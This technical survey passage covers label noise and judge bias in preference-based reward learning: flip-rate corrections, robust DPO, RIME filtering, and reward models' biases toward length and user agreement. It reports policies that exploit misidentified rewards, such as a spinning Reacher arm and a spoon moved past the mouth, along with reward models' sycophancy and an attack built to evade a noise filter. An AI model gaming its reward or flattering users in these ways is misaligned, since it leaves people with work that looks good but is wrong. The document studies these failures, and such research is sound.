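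The study made systematic mistakes less likely than in most crowd work. Participants were given a written standard that ranked behaviors from best to worst. For Reacher, staying near the target was best, followed by reaching it several times, then reaching it once and leaving. The researchers also trained a separate reward function for each person, so they didn't have to combine one person's 3 out of 4 with another's 3 out of 12. The results show that R4 can cope with uneven ratings from well-instructed people, but the study didn't test it on a large crowd.

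### Answers without a preference behind them

All of these methods assume that each person has an opinion and that the label records it, perhaps with some error. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption is false for many labels used to train chatbots. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people apparently had no settled opinion but answered anyway.

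Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four kinds:

- **Non-attitudes.** The person has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- **Constructed preferences.** The person forms an opinion on the spot, based on whatever stands out, and might form a different one tomorrow.
- **Measurement artifacts.** The label reflects a fault in the process, such as careless reading or a confusing scale.
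- **Genuine preferences.** The person has a real view that stays fairly stable when the question returns or the wording changes.

PRISM is a data set in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. When the same person scored nearly identical material twice, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

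In 44 of these cases, the prompt and answer were identical both times. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions describe only cases where the rating changed by 15 points or more, so they don't mean that most labels in PRISM are non-attitudes. The classification also relied on the researchers' reading of each case.

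In a second data set, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs of these requests equivalent apart from wording. A person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. In a pair asking for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, one person rated one request 100 and the other 0.

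### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

In the paper, removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters were also more lenient, giving harm scores about 13 points lower on average, which suggests that their inconsistency wasn't only random error. A developer couldn't easily screen for inconsistency in advance, because age, politics, education and other traits predicted almost none of it.

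"Inconsistent" here, however, describes how much a person's ratings varied across requests on the same theme, not whether the person changed an answer to the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings and counted a ratio well below 1 as consistent.

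That measure can penalize careful judgment. Suppose one rater gives every request about weapons an 80 and every request about privacy a 20. These ratings don't vary within a theme, so the rater looks perfectly consistent. A second rater reads each request and, in both themes, gives dangerous ones a 90 and harmless ones a 10. These ratings vary about as much within a theme as across themes, so the ratio is close to 1 and the rater looks inconsistent. A filter based on this ratio would keep the first rater and remove the second, even though the second judged each request individually.

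In the detailed simulation, five raters at a time voted on each prompt. Compared with drawing raters from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. Selecting either half changes borderline verdicts, but the flips don't show which group was right, because PluriHarms has no correct answers to compare them with. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether filtering raters this way produces better reward models.

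Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the strongest reply to their argument, which is that better statistical models could account for the problem. A Bradley-Terry model can include a separate reliability parameter for each person, as in Crowd-BT, and another parameter for how hard each item is to judge. If people answer at random about greetings, the model could learn to give those labels little weight. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that someone who chooses one answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

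They respond that different kinds of bad label need different remedies. A developer should discard non-attitudes but rewrite a question that people understand in different ways. They add that the inconsistent raters were lenient as a group, which random error can't explain.

The reply works well for non-attitudes, because random answers waste money but favor no particular feature. It works less well when wording or presentation pushes most people in the same direction. The model then has the same limit as Dawid and Skene's method, because it can learn only from the crowd's answers. Chatbot training can make this worse by optimizing responses for the judges' approval.

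To test for unstable answers, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each person 5% to 8% of the items twice, at least 20 items apart. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeats would expose someone who clicks at random, but not a worker who always prefers the faster cup delivery, however much it spills, because that worker's answers would be consistent.

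## Random ranking errors and how much a reward function tolerates

Random errors are easier to analyze than shared biases because one number, the flip rate e, describes them. This is the chance that a label records the opposite of what the judge would otherwise have chosen.

### How random flips shrink the gaps

Suppose a judge would prefer item i to item j with probability p. The formula for the observed win rate is the same as for a Crowd-BT worker with a reliability of 1 − e:

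(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If the flip rate e is below one half, then 1 − 2e is positive, so a higher true win rate produces a higher observed one. An item that should win more than half of its comparisons with another still does, so with enough data a Bradley-Terry fit puts the two in the right order. At a flip rate of one half, every pair looks like a coin toss, and above one half the order reverses.

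The gaps between scores do not survive as well. The Bradley-Terry model converts an observed win rate q into a gap of log(q / (1 − q)), which gives these results:

| Flip rate | True gap of 1 becomes | True gap of 2 becomes | True gap of 4 becomes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.05 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Random flips shrink large reward gaps the most. At a flip rate of 10%, a gap of 1 keeps 78% of its size, while a gap of 4 keeps only 51%. Even a much worse item wins about 10% of its comparisons because of flips, so the fitted gap levels off near 2.20, the gap that predicts a 10% win rate.

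### When the right order still picks the wrong policy

Shrinking every reward gap by the same proportion would not change which policy has the highest average reward, but shrinking some gaps more than others can.

Suppose cup deliveries are poor, fair or excellent, with true returns of 0, 1 and 4. A cautious policy always makes a fair delivery, for an average of 1. A bold policy makes an excellent delivery 30% of the time and a poor one otherwise, for a better average of 1.2. Now suppose the judge compares fair and excellent deliveries only with poor ones, and 10% of the labels flip. The fitted returns are 0, 0.78 and 2.05, which still rank the three deliveries correctly. But the cautious policy now averages 0.78 and the bold one 0.61, so reinforcement learning would favor the cautious policy, even though its true average is lower.

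Comparing fair deliveries directly with excellent ones helps. If the judge compares all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives returns of about 0, 0.67 and 2.31, which puts the bold policy slightly ahead again, by 0.69 to 0.67.

The guarantee about order also requires a lot of data. With a true gap of 1 and a 10% flip rate, the better item wins 68% of comparisons. If a judge compares the two items five times, the worse one wins the majority 18% of the time, compared with 12% if no labels flip. With 25 comparisons, the chance falls to about 3%. Most data sets have only one or a few labels per pair, so the reward network has to combine evidence from similar pairs.

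### Why some errors count for more

At a predicted gap of 2, a flipped label produces a gradient about seven times as large as a correct one does. At a gap of 4, the network gives the labeled loser a probability of 0.018 if the label is correct and 0.982 if it is flipped, so one flipped pair offsets about 55 correct pairs with the same gap.

This follows from the model's assumptions about judges. At a gap of 4, the model predicts about one wrong answer in 56, so a single error among 56 labels is consistent with that gap. A 10% flip rate produces more than six errors among 56 labels, and the gap has to shrink to 2.05 to fit that many.

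For a near-tie with a gap of 0.2, a flipped pair offsets only 1.2 correct ones, and a 10% flip rate reduces the gap to 0.16. Even if the fit reverses such a pair, a policy loses little by preferring the slightly worse behavior.

This may partly explain why accuracy predicted the crowd experiment's results so poorly. A judge who errs only on closely matched pairs does little harm, while one who misclicks on 10% of all pairs also reverses some of the most obvious ones.

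### Swapping neighbors in a ranking

In 2019, Brown and colleagues tested T-REX with artificial ranking errors on the simulated robot Hopper. They took the nine worst recordings from a training run, which make 36 pairs, and sorted them by true return. They swapped randomly chosen neighbors in the list, using more swaps for higher noise levels, and counted how many pairs were then in the wrong order. Averaged over nine runs per noise level, T-REX's performance stayed fairly good until about 15% of pairs were wrong, and then declined gradually.

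Fifteen percent of 36 pairs is about five. Swapping neighbors is the mildest way to get five pairs wrong, because each swap reverses two recordings that are next to each other in the list. More serious mistakes need many swaps. The most damaging error, ranking the worst recording above the best, was impossible at the 15% level. It reverses that pair and also puts each of the seven recordings in between in the wrong order relative to at least one of those two, which makes at least eight wrong pairs, or 22%.

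Flipping each label independently is a harsher test, because it can reverse the best and worst recordings as easily as any other pair. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran this test on PEBBLE, which collects preferences while the policy trains. A program compared clips by their true reward, then flipped a fixed share of the answers. On a task where a simulated robot arm presses a button, PEBBLE succeeded 100% of the time with correct labels and 93% with 10% of them flipped. With 30% flipped, it succeeded only 22% of the time, even though it received twice as many labels. On a walking task, its return fell from 877 with correct labels to 749 with 10% flipped and 431 with 30% flipped.

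The two experiments differ in how they collect data as well as in the type of error. PEBBLE's reward function influences which behavior the robot tries next, and so which clips the judge sees, whereas T-REX learns from a fixed set of recordings. The 15% figure is for swaps between neighbors in a ranking of nine recordings of one robot, so there is little reason to use it as a general limit.

### Random labels for a chatbot reward model

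In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) corrupted the ratings used to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model for language models. In the data set, HelpSteer2, people rate how much better one answer is than another on a seven-level scale from −3 to 3. The reward model learns a score for each answer and how large a gap in scores corresponds to each level.

In the main test, they replaced a share of the ratings with random draws from the seven levels. The table shows how often the reward model then scored the better answer higher on two benchmarks, where guessing would score about 0.5. The third column is calculated from the seven levels. If the original rating favored one answer, a random draw has a three-in-seven chance of favoring the other and a one-in-seven chance of being a tie.

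| Ratings replaced | RewardBench | Share of pairs reversed | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0% | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 11% | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 21% | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 32% | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 43% | 0.452 |

The reward model still scored well above chance on RewardBench when three quarters of the ratings were replaced with random ones. This is less surprising given that only about a third of the pairs were reversed. The remaining quarter of the ratings were all informative, and the random ratings favored each answer equally often.

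Small differences in these results mean little. For example, RewardBench's reasoning score rose from 0.619 to 0.724 when the share of random ratings went from 50% to 75%, which is unlikely to be a real benefit of the added randomness. The benchmarks measure how well the reward model orders existing answers, but a policy trained on it might still exploit its mistakes.

Shifting the ratings by one level did almost no harm. RewardBench scores stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, and the highest came from the run that shifted every rating. Afsharrad and colleagues call this noise systematic, but their program set the direction of each shift at random. A shift of one level also can't reverse a preference, because it can turn a 1 into a 0 or a 2 but not into a −1.

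The result therefore shows that the reward model tolerates imprecise ratings. It doesn't cover a judge who shifts every rating in the same direction. For example, a judge who always adds a level to whichever answer appears first would turn ties into preferences for that answer.

### Subtracting the expected effect of flips

A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with a score based on how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The same correction works for an ordinary reward model.

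Let L be the usual loss with the label as recorded, and L′ the loss with the label reversed. The corrected loss is

((1 − e)L − eL′) / (1 − 2e).

Suppose the predicted gap is 2 and the flip rate is 10%. The ordinary loss is 0.127 if the label is correct and 2.127 if it is flipped. The corrected losses are

- correct label: (0.9 × 0.127 − 0.1 × 2.127) / 0.8 = −0.123
- flipped label: (0.9 × 2.127 − 0.1 × 0.127) / 0.8 = 2.377.

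Since 90% of labels are correct and 10% are flipped, the average loss is 0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127, exactly what clean labels would have given. This equality holds at any gap, so with enough data the corrected fit recovers the true gaps.

Chowdhury and colleagues show that the correction increases the pull of every pair by the same amount, e / (1 − 2e), or 0.125 in this example. It doesn't identify which labels are wrong, so flipped pairs also pull harder in the wrong direction, and the method relies on correct pairs outnumbering them. A network flexible enough to memorize each pair could do worse with the correction, because a pair's pull never falls to zero, even after the network has memorized it.

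The correction also can't restore the information lost to flipped labels. In Chowdhury and colleagues' theory, reaching a given quality at flip rate e takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as with clean labels. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

The researchers tested the method by training GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, to write positive movie reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they flipped the labels on 40% of the 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO had an average reward of 0.88 and the corrected version 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. When they trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning instead, the correction raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94. The conditions were favorable because the researchers had set the flip rate themselves, flipped labels completely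 at random, and removed near-ties from the data.

A common alternative, label smoothing, adds a little of the reversed loss instead of subtracting it: (1 − e)L + eL′. This discourages extreme scores, but it shrinks the gaps between scores a second time. A true gap of 2 that flips have already reduced to 1.42 falls to 1.07. In the movie review test, the smoothed version of DPO scored 0.83, lower than ordinary DPO.

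### What happens when the guess is wrong

The corrected loss requires the flip rate e, which real data sets don't include. If the developer guesses a flip rate of g, the fitted model's estimate of the true win rate is (q − g) / (1 − 2g), where q is the observed win rate. The table shows the fitted gaps when the real flip rate is 10%.

| Guessed flip rate | True gap of 1 | True gap of 2 | True gap of 4 |
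|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.05 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 1.65 | 2.56 |
| 10% (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 15% | 1.18 | 2.67 | No limit |
| 20% | 1.44 | No limit | No limit |

Guessing too low an error rate leaves part of the shrinkage in place, but guessing too high can be much worse. If the developer assumes 15% and the better item in a pair loses only 11% of the time, the formula gives a true win rate above 100%. No finite gap in scores can produce that rate, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it, such as a limit on the size of the scores.

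One way to estimate e is to include pairs with an obvious answer and count the mistakes. But if the true rate is 10%, an estimate from 100 such pairs would have a standard error of about three percentage points. For a gap of 4, any guess above 11.4% is too high, so it is safer to guess low.

Chowdhury and colleagues didn't know the flip rate in the HH-RLHF chatbot data, so they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 10% worked best. Training Llama-2-7B with that setting raised its win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing. GPT-4 judged the answers, so the gain may partly reflect its preferences. In 2026, an automatic checker flagged 39% of HH-RLHF samples as noisy. The best setting is far below that figure, which adds to the doubts about it.

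### Estimating how reliable the judge is

A single flip rate assumes that a judge is as likely to misjudge an obvious pair as a close one. The main alternative is to multiply every score by a reliability, β, before computing the Bradley-Terry probability:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(i) − r(j))))

where e is again the constant 2.718, not the flip rate. A β of 0 describes someone who answers at random, and a very high β describes someone who always picks the better item. With a β of 0.5, the judge is wrong 38% of the time at a gap of 1 but less than 1% of the time at a gap of 10. Under a 10% flip rate, the error rate at a gap of 10 would still be 10%.

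Comparisons from one judge can't determine β if the scores can be any size, because doubling β and halving every score gives the same predictions. To estimate β, the developer needs a task on which the right scores are known. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, had a simulated person give feedback on four known reward functions, five times for each, and fitted β to the answers. They then used that value to learn an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback.

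In their simulated grid worlds, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true β, and much better than a default of 1 when the person was unreliable. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the judge mistakenly prefers cup delivery C, with a return of 1, to D, with a return of 3. With a β of 0.3, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of 35%. With a β of 3, the probability is 0.25%, so a single mistake counts heavily against the true reward function. Underestimating β instead makes the program take longer to settle on a reward function.

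This seems to contradict the advice to guess a low flip rate, which means assuming a more reliable judge. But the two methods use their guesses differently. A low β reduces the influence of each answer, while a high guess for the flip rate makes the corrected loss increase that influence to undo shrinkage that didn't occur.

Fitting β can also help with some systematic errors, but not reliably. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with several biases. Fitting β improved the learned rewards for people who thought too little about the future, but not for people who were too optimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, a program given the exact bias often did much better. In a test with seven real people, fitting β helped when they gave demonstrations through a deliberately awkward interface, but made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly.

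### Discarding suspect pairs

RIME, which Cheng and colleagues introduced alongside their tests of PEBBLE, is meant to identify individual wrong labels by their loss. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions, so a label with a very high loss early in training is more likely to be wrong.

The cutoff depends on how well the network fits the correct labels. If every correctly labeled pair has a loss of at most 0.1, the network gives the better clip a probability of at least 90.5%. Flipping the label on such a pair would give the labeled winner a probability of at most 9.5% and a loss of at least 2.35, so any cutoff between 0.1 and 2.35 separates correct labels from flipped ones. But if some correctly labeled pairs have losses of 0.69 or more, as can easily happen when two clips are almost equally good, the two groups overlap and no cutoff separates them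 perfectly.

RIME estimates the loss cutoff from the highest loss among the pairs it trusted in the previous update. It adds a margin for uncertainty because new behavior by the robot can also produce high losses, and it shrinks this margin over time. RIME leaves out pairs above the cutoff unless the network gives the labeled winner a probability below one in a thousand. In that case, it reverses the label and trains on the pair.

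The table shows results with 30% of labels flipped. The first two rows are returns and the last two are success rates. ADT is a simpler method that drops a fixed share of the highest-loss pairs.

| Task | PEBBLE | With label smoothing | With ADT | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, two legs | 431 | 425 | 572 | 741 |
| Walking, four legs | 125 | 117 | 295 | 301 |
| Pressing a button | 22.0% | 27.8% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
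| Hammering | 8.6% | 4.2% | 37.6% | 58.5% |

Both methods that remove pairs did much better than label smoothing. This is consistent with some errors mattering more than others, since the flipped labels with the highest losses also affect the reward function most. Flipped near-ties affect it least, so a filter that misses them does little harm.

RIME can run without a known flip rate, but it needs a reward function that is already mostly right. If the early reward function favors fast cup deliveries, the correct label on a slow, careful one has a high loss, and RIME may discard or reverse it. Cheng and colleagues reduce this risk by first training the reward network to reward unfamiliar states, so that it doesn't start from random values. Without this step, the return on the two-legged walking task fell from 741 to 457.

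It also needs more labels as errors increase. With 10,000 labels on the button task, its success rate fell from 99.9% at a 10% flip rate to 38.8% at 30%. With 20,000 labels, its success rate at the 30% flip rate was 80.0%.

*RIME* includes a small test in which five students with no robotics background compared clips of Hopper learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted an expert-written reward function. With 100 of these labels, RIME still trained the robot to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If the students' errors had been random flips at a rate of 40%, 100 labels would have contained about as much information as four clean ones. More likely, many of the contradictions were close calls, or the students had a slightly different idea of a good backflip.

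*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested RIME against errors designed to get past its filter. The researchers flipped labels on pairs where the reward function already favoured the wrong answer, so that the false labels had low losses. To their surprise, this didn't always defeat the filter, and how well such methods worked seemed to depend on the task. The attack requires knowing the right answers, but a judge's bias can have a similar effect unintentionally. Once the reward function has learned the bias, the biased labels have low losses, and the filter is more likely to discard the correct labels that contradict them.

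## How a judge's bias enters the reward and grows under optimization

Collecting more rankings averages out random errors but not systematic ones, which recur in every new batch. A ranking doesn't distinguish what the judge wants from what merely sways the judge, so the reward function learns to reward both.

### Progress and polish

Suppose a developer cares only about progress on a task, but the judge also likes polish and scores each demonstration as

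progress + 0.3 × polish.

No demonstration has more than 5 units of polish, so the bias adds at most 1.5 points. The judge correctly orders any two demonstrations whose progress differs by more than that. If progress and polish are independent and spread evenly, progress from 0 to 10 and polish from 0 to 5, the judge gets about 95% of pairs right.

The other 5% are enough for the reward function to learn the bias. For example, the judge ranks a demonstration with progress 5 and polish 5 (a score of 6.5) above one with progress 6 and polish 1 (6.3). If the reward is progress + w × polish, then 5 + 5w > 6 + w, so w must be above 0.25, which rules out the correct value of zero. The judge also ranks a demonstration with progress 7 and no polish above the first demonstration, so w must be below 0.4. Further pairs narrow w towards 0.3.

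Reinforcement learning then searches for the behavior that earns the most reward, even if it is unlike any demonstration. A policy with progress 2 and polish 40 scores 2 + 12 = 14, which beats the 10 scored by a policy with progress 10 and no polish. The bias toward polish adds 12 points here, compared with at most 1.5 in the data.

How much harm this does depends on how easily the policy can add polish. One unit of progress earns as much reward as 3.3 units of polish. Training therefore still favors progress if the effort that adds one unit of progress would add only two units of polish, but if it would add four, training favors polish for as long as there is more to add.

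### Correct labels, accurate rewards and failed policies

A reward function can go wrong in this way even if the judge makes no mistakes. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they took a policy trained on the true reward, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 runs. They labeled all 52,326 pairs of runs using the true reward, so every label was correct. They then fitted a reward network to these labels, tested it on 1,770 pairs from separate recordings, and used it to train a policy.

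| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward functions rated these policies above the successful ones, so the reinforcement learning algorithm did not cause the failures. In Reacher, the policy that usually failed scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while the one trained on the true reward scored 3.4.

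The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the recordings, faster movement went with slightly higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. That weight mattered little on the test pairs, but the policy reached speeds far outside the recordings, much like the policy with 40 units of polish. In the feeding task, most recordings approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance instead of a smaller absolute one, so moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head earned more reward than feeding the person.

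Irrelevant inputs, which Tien and colleagues call distractor features, caused much of the trouble. Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force used, but the network also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. Removing these distractors greatly improved the policy, almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward function needs.

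Missing inputs can be just as harmful. When the reward network in the feeding task couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same missing inputs succeeded 99% of the time. A judge who ranks by something the reward network can't observe creates this problem even if every ranking is correct.

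Increasing the number of correctly labeled pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in the feeding task, but only from 0% to 1% in itch scratching. The failure doesn't occur in every task. In HalfCheetah, where the true reward is almost entirely forward speed, the reward functions fitted to the larger data sets were roughly right.

### What label noise adds

Tien and colleagues then simulated four kinds of imperfect judge:

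- **Stochastic.** The judge errs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, mostly on close pairs.
- **Myopic.** The judge gives less weight to the earlier parts of a recording.
- **Skipping.** The judge declines to compare two recordings if both are poor.
- **Mistaken.** The judge reverses 10% of labels at random.

Test accuracy stayed high under all four judges, but the policies did much worse. With the stochastic and skipping judges, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some reward functions with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. Misidentified rewards therefore arise even without ranking errors, and ranking errors make them worse.

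The stochastic result is surprising because the Bradley-Terry loss assumes exactly this kind of error and the judge mislabeled only about 3% of pairs. The harm was greatest when the network also had distractor features. One plausible reason is that wrong labels on close pairs make a flexible network more likely to rely on irrelevant details.

Comparing the learned rewards with the true reward in the feeding task shows why testing on demonstrations missed the problem. On behavior like the demonstrations, the reward function trained on stochastic labels was closer to the true reward than the one trained on perfect labels, at a distance of 0.136 versus 0.165. On the behavior that reinforcement learning produced, it was further away, at 0.164 versus 0.130. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found a similar problem in language models, where pairwise accuracy barely changed even when corrupted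 labels had halved the reward signal.

When Tien and colleagues penalized the policy for straying from the recordings, performance got worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. Giving the itch-scratching network an input that directly indicated a successful scratch helped a lot, but a developer has to know which input to add.

Another approach is to choose more informative recordings for the judge. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid tasks with deliberate false clues. In some, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. Good recordings end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a reward function may learn to reward calm water. Their method, IMPEC, gives the judge the recordings whose rank would most reduce the network's uncertainty. In a version with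 lava to avoid, it raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because fewer runs learned the false goal. The statistical evidence is weak because each method had only five runs.

Better-chosen recordings help only if the judge ranks them correctly. With the judge who likes polish, they would make the estimate of the 0.3 weight more precise.

### How much damage a small error can do

The guarantee that Brown and colleagues proved for D-REX includes the term 2e / (1 − γ), where e is the largest reward error and γ is the discount factor. If e is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, this term equals 2 units of return. With that discount factor, errors at each step can add up to at most 100 times the largest error, so the learned reward can overrate the trained policy by up to 1 unit and underrate the best policy by up to 1 unit.

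Because e is the largest error in any state, it counts errors in states that no demonstration reached. A reward function can be almost perfect on the recordings and still have a large e because it is wrong about a state they don't contain, such as a rapidly spinning arm. The bound describes a worst case in which the policy keeps returning to the most overrated states, but reinforcement learning tends to push the policy toward those states.

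*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate a program's model of a person must be for the program to infer that person's reward function. The paper covers demonstrations instead of rankings, but the problem is similar. The program typically assumes that the person makes only random errors, but people also have biases.

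The first result is that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, one can construct a person whose behavior differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state, but whose reward function the program gets badly wrong.

In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers have higher reward when a hidden parameter θ is near 0, and high numbers do when it is near 1. The person behaves as the model predicts, except that when θ is below 0.001 they strongly favor a tiny interval around one number, such as 0.9. The interval can be so narrow that the person's overall behavior hardly changes. If this person chooses 0.9, the program infers that θ is high, even though the best explanation for the choice is that θ is almost zero.

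Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. Their second result assumes that people respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Then

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × D,

where D measures how far the person's behavior is from the model's predictions, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c is larger when behavior depends more sharply on the reward parameters. Halving D halves the bound. Since the bound is on the squared error, the corresponding limit on the error itself falls by only about 30%.

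Experiments by Hong and colleagues supported the optimistic result. They simulated people who were shortsighted or underestimated the chance of slipping, and recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The inferred reward improved steadily as the model got closer to people's actual behavior. However, the assumption fails in a simple navigation task included in the paper.

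The optimistic result is consistent with the polish example, where the judge's weight on polish is off by only 0.3, because it limits the error in the reward parameters but not how much a policy loses by optimizing the wrong reward. Hong and colleagues note that some environments greatly amplify small disagreements about rewards.

### Learning the bias itself

A developer who knew that the judge overvalued polish by 0.3 per unit could subtract that bias from the reward. But the developer can't identify the bias from the rankings alone, because a judge who is biased towards polish and one who sincerely values it at 0.3 rank every pair the same way.

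*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that any behavior is consistent with any reward function, given a suitable assumption about how the person plans. For instance, someone who perfectly maximizes a reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimizes its negative.

Learning a bias therefore requires an extra assumption, and Shah and colleagues tested two. Their simulated demonstrators moved around small grids. Some planned optimally and others had one of five biases, such as shortsightedness or overconfidence, and each type was tested with and without random errors. A neural network learned how the demonstrators planned, and the researchers then used it to infer the demonstrators' rewards. One version received the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. The other received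 none but started with a network trained to plan optimally, assuming that the demonstrators were close to optimal.

| Assumption about the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from optimal planning | 86.4% |
| Random errors only | 79.7% |
| No errors | 67.0% |
| Learned, with neither form of help | 2.6% |

The learned models did better on average, but the neural network was an imprecise planner. For an optimal demonstrator, exact calculation achieved 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues therefore call their findings mixed. However, when the demonstrator made random errors but exact calculation assumed none, it achieved only 8.7%.

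For rankings, the equivalent of known rewards is a set of pairs with known answers, like those used to check crowd workers. If the judge consistently favors polish on these pairs, the developer can correct for that bias on other pairs, provided the judge has the same bias there.

Some biases come from what judges believe an agent can do. A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) found that these beliefs significantly affect preferences. For example, a judge who thinks the cup-carrying robot is clumsy might prefer a slow route even when a fast one would be safe. In the study, simple interventions changed judges' beliefs, so developers may be able to reduce this bias before collecting labels.

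### Length, style and agreement in reward models

In text, polish can mean length, extra paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold type. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats all of these as style biases in reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard leaderboard, for several biases.

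One test for length bias gave reward models three answers to each of a set of school mathematics questions: a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a long correct answer. The oldest model could not reliably distinguish the concise correct answers from the wrong ones, but it usually scored the long correct answers higher. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to reject a correct answer if it was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

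All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a wrong answer that began with an expression of doubt. Adding doubt to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether the models favored answers that agreed with the user. They used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. An ideal model would agree with 0% of wrong suggestions and 100% of right ones.

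| Reward model | Agrees with wrong suggestion | Agrees with right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (oldest) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The reward models also favored or penalized text that resembled the writing of particular language models. This effect was usually weak, with an average correlation of about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some. The tests don't show how much of any bias came from the judges' labels, because the underlying language model or the training process could also have contributed.

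### Removing one bias at a time

Fein and colleagues corrected some of these biases without retraining. To find a "length direction" inside a reward model, they averaged its internal activations over long answers and subtracted the average over short ones. They then removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its reward. In the oldest model, this cut the correlation between length and reward on a separate benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy over the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

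The method also worked for expressions of doubt, but not for agreement. When it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also made something else worse, such as by reducing agreement with right ones. The models seem to use much the same internal signal for both kinds of agreement, which makes sense because agreeing with a user who is right is often correct.

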